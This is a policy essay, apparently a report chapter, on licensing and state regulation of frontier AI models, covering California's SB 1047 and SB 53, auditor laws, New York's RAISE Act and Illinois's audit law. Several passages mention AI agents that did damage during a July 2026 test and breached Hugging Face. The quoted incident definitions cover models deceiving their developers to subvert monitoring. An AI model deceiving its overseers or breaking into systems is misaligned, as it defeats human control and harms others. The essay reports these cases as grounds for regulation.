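If developers need a licence to release a model, the authority can examine the finished model before deciding. But by then thieves can steal the weights and the developer's own staff can use the model. A refusal would also waste an investment of hundreds of millions of dollars, so the authority would face intense pressure to approve. A licence to train avoids these problems, but the authority must grant or refuse it before anyone knows what the model will be able to do. Engineers can predict fairly well how the model's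 average error will fall as they add computation, but not which skills it will gain. The authority would therefore have to judge the developer's security, its plans for testing during the run and its readiness to stop, perhaps along with results from smaller models of the same design. It would also have to decide when further training of a released model counts as a new run, a question that becomes much more urgent when the developer can't proceed without an answer.

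### The case for licensing

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Anderljung and colleagues, including some at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, makes the best-known argument for federal control of this kind. It argues that ordinary regulation suits frontier models poorly for three reasons: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, sometimes after release; developers struggle to prevent misuse of deployed models; and models can spread fast through theft, copying or open publication. The paper proposes safety standards, registration and reporting, with licences as one way to enforce compliance.

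Punishment after the fact works badly against catastrophic risks. If a model helped someone start an epidemic, no fine would undo it, and the damage would exceed what any company could pay. Because a company can't lose more than it owns, it will take larger risks than society would want. Licensing applies earlier and puts the burden of proof on the developer, who knows most about the system. The events of July 2026 strengthen the case for starting oversight before release, because the agents did their damage during a test.

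Some people who work on the technology would go further than licensing. The Los Angeles Times reported that the employees who endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill included Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher on OpenAI's safety systems, and Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. Their endorsements are not evidence of how most of their colleagues see the risk.

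Drug and nuclear regulation are less helpful precedents for licensing AI training than they appear. Congress first required drug makers to show safety before sale in 1938, after a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than a hundred people in 1937. Nuclear power was licensed before its first serious accident, but it began as a government monopoly, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies in only if they obtained licenses. With AI, the government would be imposing licenses on a rich private industry that already exists, without a disaster on the scale of the 1937 poisonings to prompt it to act.

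### The objections

Licensing may protect the companies it is supposed to restrain. Large developers can afford lawyers and test teams, while a newcomer has to pay for them before earning anything. S. 2938's minimum fine comes to $365 million over a year, which the largest companies might survive but a start-up would not. A pause would protect large developers even more, because they could go on selling their existing models while competitors couldn't train their own. Altman's early enthusiasm for licensing made many people suspicious because it could protect large developers. By May 2025 he had changed his mind, and he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for the country's lead. The defence of licensing is that a run of 10^26 operations already costs far more than most firms can afford, so a licence would add little to the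 cost. This defence holds for a high threshold, less well for 10^25, and not at all for the pause.

There is also no agreed test for whether a model is safe. A trial can measure a drug's effects for a defined use, but people can use a general-purpose model for almost anything. Without a standard, an agency might approve every application or refuse them all, and refusing them all would amount to a ban if training required approval. Supporters can answer that a licence need not certify safety and could instead depend on conditions that inspectors can check today, such as whether the weights are well protected and whether someone has the authority to stop the run. American regulators relied on wide engineering margins to license commercial reactors for well over a decade before the first full study of accident probabilities appeared in 1975. It isn't clear what the equivalent margin would be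 for an AI model, though. S. 2938's approach of testing first and planning for licensing afterwards seems to better reflect this gap in knowledge, but it takes longer.

Licensing would be especially difficult for developers who publish their weights. Once anyone can download a model, its developer can't monitor its use, withdraw it or stop others from removing its safeguards, and so couldn't meet any licence condition that requires continuing control. S. 2938 explicitly counts an open-source release as deployment. It also treats anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered system for commercial use as a developer, so a small firm that adapted a large open model might have to join the federal programme or face the daily fine. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would forbid such modifications. There is still a strong case for reviewing open models before release, because release is irreversible.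 Congress could keep that review and remove most of the burden by putting the duties only on the original developer.

Daniel Castro, president of the technology policy think tank ITIF, argued that banning more capable AI would sacrifice medical breakthroughs, scientific research and productivity, and would keep costs high for families (ITIF 2026). This is a serious objection to an open-ended pause, but it has less force against a licence with a deadline for decisions, which would delay a few very large models by months and leave existing ones in use. How much delay is worth accepting depends on how likely a catastrophe is, and the two sides' estimates differ by orders of magnitude. Opponents also argue that foreign developers would gain, but that depends on how far US law can reach them.

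The first of two likely constitutional challenges is that a licence to publish a model restrains speech in advance, which the First Amendment rarely permits. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that the government could not require a licence before a mathematician published encryption source code, although the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. Model weights have a weaker claim to protection than source code, since they are billions of numbers that no person wrote or can read. Another appeals court, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), treated code as speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law targeted what the program did. A licence to train looks more likely to survive a challenge than a restriction on releasing open weights, because it regulates the operation of machines before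 there is anything to publish.

The second challenge is that Congress cannot give an agency lawmaking power without an "intelligible principle" to guide it. A statute that only told a new department to write safety rules for advanced AI would invite that argument. The Supreme Court has not struck down a federal law on this ground since 1935, and in 2025 it rejected such a challenge to a telephone subsidy programme. Congress could also reduce the risk by naming the dangers the department must consider. S. 2938 avoids most of the problem because the Energy Secretary's replacement for the 10^26 threshold would take effect only if Congress enacted a resolution approving it. The Sanders–Casar bill would have the department's secretary adjust the threshold every year, which is easier to challenge in court but would allow the threshold to follow the technology without another vote.

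## California: from a vetoed bill to a law in force

Congress has not moved any bill to license AI training out of committee, but in August 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers to meet certain duties before starting a training run. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, had introduced SB 1047, formally the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, on February 7 of that year. The Assembly approved it 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9, according to an encyclopedia entry on the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. Exactly a year later he signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, which requires much less of developers.

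### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, if that computation cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when the run began. The cost test would have exempted more runs as computing got cheaper. At the speed Meta reported for Llama 3, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours, so a run just over the compute threshold would have been exempt once cloud firms charged less than about $1.44 per chip-hour. A company could also become a covered developer by fine-tuning someone else's covered model, if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million.

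The vetoed bill would have required a developer, before training began, to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated hackers. It would also have required a written safety and security protocol explaining how the developer would test for dangerous abilities and when it would shut the model down. The protocol would have had to address the risk of someone using the model to create another dangerous model. The bill would have made the developer publish a redacted copy, show the attorney general the full version on request, and make senior staff responsible for following the protocol.

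The developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, which meant stopping the training run, the model and every derivative under the developer's control. Open-weight developers therefore did not have to be able to stop copies that others had downloaded and controlled. Operators of large computing clusters also had to be able to cut off customers, and had to check who was renting enough computing power to train a covered model. No official could order a shutdown directly, though the attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction.

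The developer had a second set of duties before it released the model or used it for anything beyond training and evaluation. It had to test whether the model could cause "critical harm", keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. Critical harm included mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from acts by a poorly supervised model that would be crimes if a human committed them. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not use or release the model. This resembled a licensing rule, but the developer made the decision and the state could only challenge it in court.

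From January 1, 2026, each developer would have had to hire an outside auditor every year, give the auditor unredacted documents and publish a redacted report. The chief technology officer or someone more senior would have had to sign a yearly statement of compliance. Developers would also have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general.

If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For the smallest covered training run, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also have sought damages, including punitive damages. Developers could not have used contracts to shift liability to customers, and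 courts could have disregarded subsidiaries set up to avoid liability.

The bill would also have required California's Government Operations Agency to reset the compute threshold by regulation each year from 2027, subject to approval by a new Board of Frontier Models. If the agency missed the deadline, the original figures would have stayed in force. The agency could not have changed the $100 million cost test, which would have risen only with inflation.

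### The veto

Newsom objected to using size as the criterion. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he complained that the bill would apply strict standards to large models without properly considering whether they were deployed in high-risk settings. He also warned in his veto message that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. Wiener answered that the veto left companies free to build an extremely powerful technology with no binding restrictions from US policymakers, since Congress had done so little.

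The complaint about deployment doesn't fit very well with the harms that SB 1047 targeted, because a general chatbot could help someone make a weapon even if no hospital or power station ever used it. The complaint about small models is stronger, because the fixed cost test would have kept cheap models outside the bill however low the agency set the compute threshold. But Newsom later signed SB 53, which has the same 10^26 threshold, so he evidently didn't consider a size criterion reason enough to veto a bill. The two bills differ mainly in what they require of developers above the threshold.

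Wiener's complaint about the gap was accurate. California statutes normally take effect on the January 1 after the governor signs them, so most of SB 1047 would have applied from the start of 2025, a year before SB 53 did.

### How SB 53 differs

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to draft principles for regulating frontier models. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), was published that June and recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Wiener rebuilt SB 53 around it. An analysis for the California Assembly called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and its approach very light. According to a California Legislature floor analysis, the Assembly made its main late amendments on September 5, just over three weeks before Newsom signed the bill. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025), a report for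 the San Francisco Public Press, attributes the loss of safety and liability provisions to lobbying by the technology industry.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing costs | Over 10^26 operations |
| Duties tied to the start of training | Security, safety protocol, shutdown capability | None |
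| Condition for release | No unreasonable risk of critical harm | A published transparency report |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Largest fine | 10 percent of the run's computing cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |
| Who can change the compute threshold | A state agency, with a board's approval | The legislature |

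SB 53 divides developers into two tiers. Every frontier developer must publish basic information about its models, report critical safety incidents, protect certain whistleblowers and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Most of the heavier duties fall only on a "large frontier developer", one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The revenue test spares small companies these duties, but a laboratory with billions in investment and no product also falls in the lighter tier.

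Large developers must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that covers ten subjects, including how they decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities, how they respond if it does, how they protect unreleased weights and whether they use outside assessors. The main risks of concern are single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. In the text reproduced by AGORA, developers must describe their approach to each subject, but the law sets no minimum standard for most of them. Developers can also change their framework at any time, if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

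However, a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, which gives it a reason to make vague promises. A commitment to "considering appropriate measures" carries almost no legal risk, unlike a commitment to stopping training at a specified level of capability.

Developers must publish the transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially changed version of an old one. For the smaller developers, it covers little more than the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of any outside evaluators. They can put this in the "system card" that many companies already publish with a new model. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

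A developer that keeps a model for its own staff doesn't have to publish a transparency report, because the law defines deployment as giving access to third parties. But large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer notifies the office in writing of another "reasonable" schedule. This reporting duty is one of the few in SB 53 that can apply to a model before its release. The public can't see the summaries, because the law exempts them from California's public records act.

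### What counts as a critical safety incident

The duty to report incidents depends on a definition with four parts. The reporting chapter of SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" as any of these events involving a frontier model:

1. Any "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights", if it "results in death or bodily injury".
2. Any "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
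3. Any "loss of control" of the model "causing death or bodily injury".
4. Any case in which the model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" in order to "subvert the controls or monitoring" of that developer, if this happens "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and also "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

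The first and third parts require someone to be hurt. The second seems to require harm from an event on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion. Only the fourth covers a near miss, and it applies only if the model deceives its own developer. An AI agent could therefore break into another company's computers without creating a reportable incident, as long as nobody was hurt, the damage stayed below the catastrophic level and the agent didn't deceive its developer. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face exposed this gap, and OpenAI later asked California to strengthen the law.

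SB 1047 defined reportable incidents more broadly. It would have required a report when a model acted on its own without a user's request, when its weights escaped or when important controls failed, provided the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. A report would have been due even if no one had been injured. Newsom's veto therefore deprived California of an earlier warning system as well as stricter duties.

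SB 53's whistleblower chapter defines the same term differently. This second definition applies to foundation models of any size and counts property damage from stolen or altered weights. It helps determine which employees the law protects, but it doesn't expand what companies must report. The 15-day deadline is also uncertain. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for company lawyers, points out that the law doesn't define "discover", the event that starts the 15 days.

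### Whistleblowers and penalties

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or suitable people inside the company if they reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors every quarter, except with any director accused in a report.

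An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once the employee shows that the disclosure probably contributed to the company's action, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. SB 53 gives this strong protection to fewer people than SB 1047 would have, since SB 1047 covered all employees, including those of contractors. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 reduced the number of employees it covers. An engineer who notices a problem outside their own job must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

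Only the attorney general can sue for the law's civil penalties. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that members of the public cannot sue over noncompliance. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is 1 percent of the cost of a $100 million training run, although several violations could add up. The penalty clause names only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under that clause. SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in one respect, because the state can fine a large company for missing paperwork even if the failure harmed nobody.

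### The first year

The duties began before the state was ready. Early in 2026, the Office of Emergency Services had not yet released its official reporting system, so developers had to use contact details on its website, according to the guide for company lawyers. The companies had less to do, because the largest ones had already been publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. In December 2025, for instance, shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a framework written for SB 53.

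The public record of the first year consists mainly of these frameworks and the reports that accompany new models. Incident reports are confidential, and the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to start publishing anonymised summaries until January 1, 2027. The attorney general's summaries of whistleblower reports are due to start then too. So at the beginning of December 2026, an outsider couldn't tell from official summaries whether developers had reported many incidents, a few or none, and the absence of public reports isn't evidence that the law has prevented accidents.

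The fullest study of the law so far is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute. It describes SB 53 as a response to an "evidence dilemma", much like Collingridge's, between acting too early and acting too late. The law requires companies to disclose how they manage risk, which is meant to give legislators the evidence to write better rules.

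Carnegie's writers are well informed but not detached. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the 2025 report behind SB 53, was one of them and has since joined Anthropic. Another, Michael Chen, now works at the Office of Emergency Services, and one of the study's advisers has moved to OpenAI.

According to Singer and colleagues, how much the law achieves will depend on which companies California decides to cover, how detailed it requires their frameworks to be and how officials sort urgent incident reports from minor ones. The state also needs more people able to evaluate models, fuller information about serious incidents and a response to AI systems that might fully automate AI research. If it accepts very general frameworks, covering more companies will produce more documents without revealing much about what the companies do.

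Verifying companies' claims is the harder problem. Singer and colleagues say the approach gives government bodies the power to do this. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, argues that the law provides no systematic way to do it and leaves enforcement to press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law's text mostly supports ARI. SB 53 lets officials receive reports and punish false statements, but gives them no routine right to inspect a laboratory, test a model or read the unredacted documents. SB 1047 would have given the attorney general the full safety protocol and audit report on request. Even Newsom, whom ARI quotes, said SB 53 "does a little, not enough".

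Supporters see the law's modesty as an advantage. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good reason to let companies choose their own methods, but a less convincing reason not to check whether they used them, since an inspector can compare a company's conduct with its current framework even if the framework changes every few months.

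### Rules for auditors

On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two bills that began to build the checking system SB 53 lacked. They were SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, and AB 1405, by assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. The Assembly had passed SB 813 by 67 votes to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*.

SB 813 creates a state designation for IVOs, the outside assessors that the Great American AI Act would license federally. To qualify, an applicant must show the Government Operations Agency that it has expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing suitable measurements. It must then file annual reports on its methods, governance and any funding that might affect its independence. The enacted text is only 1,669 words, by the count in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), and leaves much of the detail to the agency.

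From January 1, 2029, AB 1405 will require anyone who sells AI audits for compliance with state law to register with the agency first. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, a law firm's account of both laws, describes the independence rules. Auditors may not review their own earlier work, accept a job where a financial interest would reasonably be expected to affect their judgment, or assign someone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the past 12 months. They must keep their reports for at least ten years, and the agency can remove violators from the register.

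Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. Bauer-Kahan told CBS News, in *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, that the industry could not be left to "grade its own homework", but these laws still allow companies to do so. SB 813 does offer one incentive to get an audit, which is that if someone sues a company over harm from its model, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. A careful company might pay for an audit to improve its position in court, though a careless one has more reason to avoid a written record of its faults.

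The audits also cover less than the word "safety" suggests. An earlier version of SB 813 also covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard", according to an analysis for the California Assembly. The final definition covers audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. For SB 53, that would largely mean checking whether a developer follows a framework it wrote itself.

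The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because it feared that California would create its own auditing standards while national and international ones were still developing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI supported both bills and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements based on what models can do. The fear of duplication has some basis, although SB 813 directs the agency to let companies reuse audits done under similar standards.

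Newsom soon sped up the timetable with an executive order on September 18. It gave the agency until May 1, 2027 to publish the criteria for IVOs and brought forward the opening of the auditor register. The law firm's account lists two opening dates for the register, May 1 and December 1, 2027. December is more plausible because, according to the same account, the order brought deadlines forward by about a year. The ban on unregistered auditors still begins in 2029.

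The order also asked experts to recommend stronger laws. The Governor of California announced their proposals on November 18 in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more kinds of incidents and maintain verified shutdown plans. Officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to develop its successors without human input.

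Newsom is now proposing much of what he rejected when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, including mandatory outside checks and the ability to shut a model down. Some of the new proposals go further, since SB 1047 covered only the largest models and required officials to go to court to order a shutdown. But these are recommendations, and most would need new legislation. Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so his successor will decide whether to sign it.

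## New York and Illinois: registration and outside audits

New York's legislature passed a frontier AI bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. The bill resembled the vetoed SB 1047 and lost many of the same provisions before it was final. Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that draws largely on the California and New York texts and adds a yearly outside audit. The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on January 1, 2027.

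### How the RAISE Act changed

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, in the form legislators had passed in June. New York governors can sign a bill after agreeing with legislators on changes that they will pass later, known as chapter amendments. Hochul objected in a memorandum that the June text would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Legislators introduced a second bill with the agreed changes on January 6, 2026, and Hochul signed it on March 27, as Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* reports. The second bill repealed and replaced the entire June text.

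| | Passed June 2025, signed December 2025 | Amended March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing costs; also distilled models costing over $5 million | Over 10^26 operations |
| Developers with the heaviest duties | Over $100 million spent in total on computing for frontier models | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous year |
| Release of an unsafe model | Banned if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
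| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours, plus a 24-hour notice if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Largest fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who receives incident reports | The attorney general and the state's homeland security division | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Start date | 90 days after signing | January 1, 2027 |

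The most important provision that the amendments removed was the ban on releasing unsafe models. The first text required a developer to test whether a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries from a biological weapon, and whether someone could use it to build another, more dangerous model. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* notes that the text didn't quantify unreasonable risk. Under the amended law, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments but may release the model whatever they show, unless its own safety framework rules that out.

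The amendments also dropped the clause on distillation. A model trained on a larger model's outputs is now covered only if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations, so developers can use distillation to stay under the threshold.

The amended law keeps the 72-hour deadline but applies it to fewer events. The original text's list of safety incidents included the theft or escape of model weights, a critical failure of the developer's controls and unauthorised use of a model, according to the National Law Review. The amended law uses California's narrower four-part definition instead. The amendments also removed an employee protection, so workers in New York must rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

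The amendments did strengthen the law in some respects. They lowered the number of casualties that counts as catastrophic from 100 to just over 50 and created a permanent supervisor with the power to write rules.

The first version of the law was due to take effect around March 19, 2026, about a week before Hochul signed the amendments that postponed it. New York therefore seems to have had a ban, on paper, on releasing unsafe models during that time.

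### New York's office and register

A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, will run the RAISE Act. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) can write rules to carry out the law, and the amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, lets it consider additional reporting requirements. For example, it could require developers to send it their frameworks, or to provide more information after an incident. It can't change the 10^26 threshold, which is in the statute, but from January 2028 it must publish a yearly report with any changes it recommends to the legislature.

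Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with DIGIT, and may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current one. The statement must contain:

- the developer's identity and every name under which it does business
- the address of its main office and of each office in New York
- for a private company, everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or did so in the past five years; for a public company, only owners of at least 50 percent
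- three contacts, the first of whom must answer questions from the government

The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the information becomes out of date. It must also pay a share of the state's cost of administering the law.

A developer can't legally operate without filing, but this is registration rather than licensing. The statement doesn't cover the model's abilities or the developer's precautions, and the law gives DIGIT no grounds for refusing a complete filing from a developer that has paid. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day after a hearing, or $365,000 over a year, which is little for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The attorney general might also be able to seek the larger penalties, since they cover any failure to "transmit a compliant document". The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports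 that a state spokesperson declined to explain how enforcement against unregistered companies would work.

The state opened an online portal for filing on November 10, 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Developers have until January 1 to register. DIGIT must publish a list of those that have filed, so outsiders will at least see which companies consider themselves covered.

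The state has had little time to build a staff. Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time hire in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Attorney General Letitia James, who enforces most of the law, announced a dedicated AI unit on November 17 (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). A new research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will test advanced systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. The state will probably depend on that centre for much of the technical scrutiny, at least at first.

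### What Illinois will audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is the first state law to require independent audits of large frontier developers. It passed with support from both parties. OpenAI and Anthropic also approved of it, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), though some other law firms give July 7.

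From January 1, 2028, Illinois will require each large developer to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor must have shown that it can do the work and have experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. Illinois doesn't license or register auditors. It also doesn't explicitly forbid auditors to review their own earlier work, although California's new law on AI auditors does.

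The auditor must determine whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section of the law on frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of internal risks and truthful statements. That section requires a framework to cover the same ten subjects as California's, but sets no level of risk that a model must stay below, so a developer could follow a weak framework and still get a clean report. Under the Great American AI Act, auditors would also judge whether a developer's precautions were adequate.

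Even so, the Illinois audit can cover some questions of substance. The section prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. To judge a company's claim that its model gives no real help with biological weapons, for example, the auditor has to look at the test results behind it. The law gives auditors access to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents. However, a developer may make them read the documents on its premises and forbid note-taking. The auditor must also assess whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have the power to do their jobs.

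Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details. Officials may request access to the report, but only with those redactions.

Skipping the audit can cost a developer $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. A bad audit carries no fine in itself, but the attorney general could use it as evidence that the developer broke its own framework, and that violation does carry a fine.

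### One developer's calendar

Suppose a company had $600 million in revenue in 2026 and has staff in New York City and Chicago working on its models. It finishes a training run just above 10^26 operations in late March 2027 and releases the model in June. With 30,000 chips at the speed assumed earlier, the run would take 96 days, so it would have begun in December 2026.

New York covers anyone who has begun a training run and intends to exceed the threshold, so the company is a frontier developer there on January 1. Its 2026 revenue makes it a large frontier developer. Illinois also covers a developer who "initiates" training, but its definition doesn't mention intention and describes a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. The company could argue that it has no obligations in Illinois until the run passes that number in March. The table assumes that the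 company takes the safer course and files in January.

| When | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | File a disclosure statement and pay the state's charge; publish a safety framework | File a disclosure statement and pay a fee; tell safety staff about their whistleblower rights and provide an anonymous reporting channel |
| April 2027 | By April 30, send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use in the first quarter | Send a similar summary, then another every three months |
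| June 2027, on or before release | Publish a transparency report with summaries of risk assessments | Publish the same information, with the summaries in machine-readable form |
| After a critical safety incident | Report to DIGIT within 72 hours | Report to the emergency management agency and the attorney general within 72 hours |
| By January 1, 2028 | Review the framework, then repeat at least once a year | Publish a framework; renew the disclosure statement; yearly audits begin |
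| By January 1, 2029 | Renew the disclosure statement | Renew the disclosure statement again |

The April 30 date follows the department's current guidance that summaries are due within 30 days of the end of each quarter, as described in the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Like California, both states also require an alert within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent danger. According to New York's website, that alert doesn't replace the 72-hour report.

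Law firms disagree about the timing of the June report in Illinois. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* gives 2028 as the start of transparency reporting, while Wilson Sonsini says only the framework and audit provisions are delayed until then. The Illinois text supports Wilson Sonsini's reading. The disagreement matters little in practice to this company, because New York requires almost the same report in 2027.

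Illinois doesn't set a deadline for finishing an audit. A company must hire an auditor during 2028, but the public might not see the first report until 2029.

The company's revenue could change these dates. If it earned only $400 million in 2026 and reached $600 million in 2027, it would be an ordinary frontier developer throughout 2027. It would still have to publish a basic transparency report, report incidents and avoid misleading statements, and Illinois would protect its whistleblowers. But it would not have to register or publish a framework, and the main fines in both states apply only to large developers. It would become a large developer on January 1, 2028, and Illinois's audit duty would begin 90 days later, on March 31.

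### How much of a patchwork

Critics of state AI laws argue that companies will have to comply with many conflicting rules. Mondaq's article on the final RAISE Act calls it "another unique state standard" and mentions its 72-hour deadline, compared with 15 days in California. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says nearly the opposite, that the three laws together form a de facto national standard.

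The texts mostly support the second view. All three laws use the same compute threshold, $500 million revenue test and four-part definition of a reportable incident. The frameworks they require cover the same ten subjects. New York asks developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, while California and Illinois ask only how they approach it, so a framework detailed enough for New York should satisfy all three. One transparency report would also work in all three states if its summaries were machine-readable. The quarterly summaries of internal risk could be the same too. A developer that wants a different schedule for them needs the agency's agreement in New York and Illinois but only has to notify California.

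A company can meet all three states' incident deadlines by reporting within 72 hours, since California's deadline is longer, and all three states require much the same short statement. In practice, New York and Illinois have shortened the deadline for the whole country, at least for incidents that a developer must report in all three states.

But a single compliance file would not meet all three states' requirements. Only New York and Illinois require registration, with separate fees and different renewal dates, and only Illinois requires an audit. California and Illinois, but not New York, require an anonymous channel for employees. Apart from the audit, these differences add some paperwork and staff time, a small burden for a company with over $500 million in revenue. The audit could cost much more, but it would cost about the same if Congress required it.

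Duplicated penalties are a more serious concern. From 2028, a company that breaks one promise in its framework could face a fine in each state, up to $3 million in total for a first violation and $7 million for a later one. The three attorneys general could also interpret the same words differently. For example, courts in California, New York and Illinois might easily disagree on whether an incident "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

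The laws could also diverge. DIGIT can add reporting requirements by rule, and Newsom's experts have proposed much stricter duties for California. So the objection is weak against the current laws but might become stronger within a few years, particularly if more states pass their own.

The states have also accepted weaker protection in exchange for this uniformity. New York gave up its ban on unsafe releases and its longer list of incidents to align with California, and any gap in California's definition of an incident now exists in all three states. Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, welcomed New York's alignment as a step towards reducing the patchwork of state laws.

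Sharing information would reduce the duplication. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. New York's law lets DIGIT pass incident reports to other government bodies and keeps them exempt from public records requests. But a developer would still have to file in each state, because none of the three laws accepts a report to another state as a substitute.

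New York and Illinois can accept a federal reporting system in place of their own if the federal rules are substantially equivalent or stricter. For Illinois, the rules must also require independent audits. The Great American AI Act would meet the audit condition, but according to the Future of Privacy Forum it gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, which looks too slow to qualify in either state.

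## The FRONTIER Act and the contest over state law

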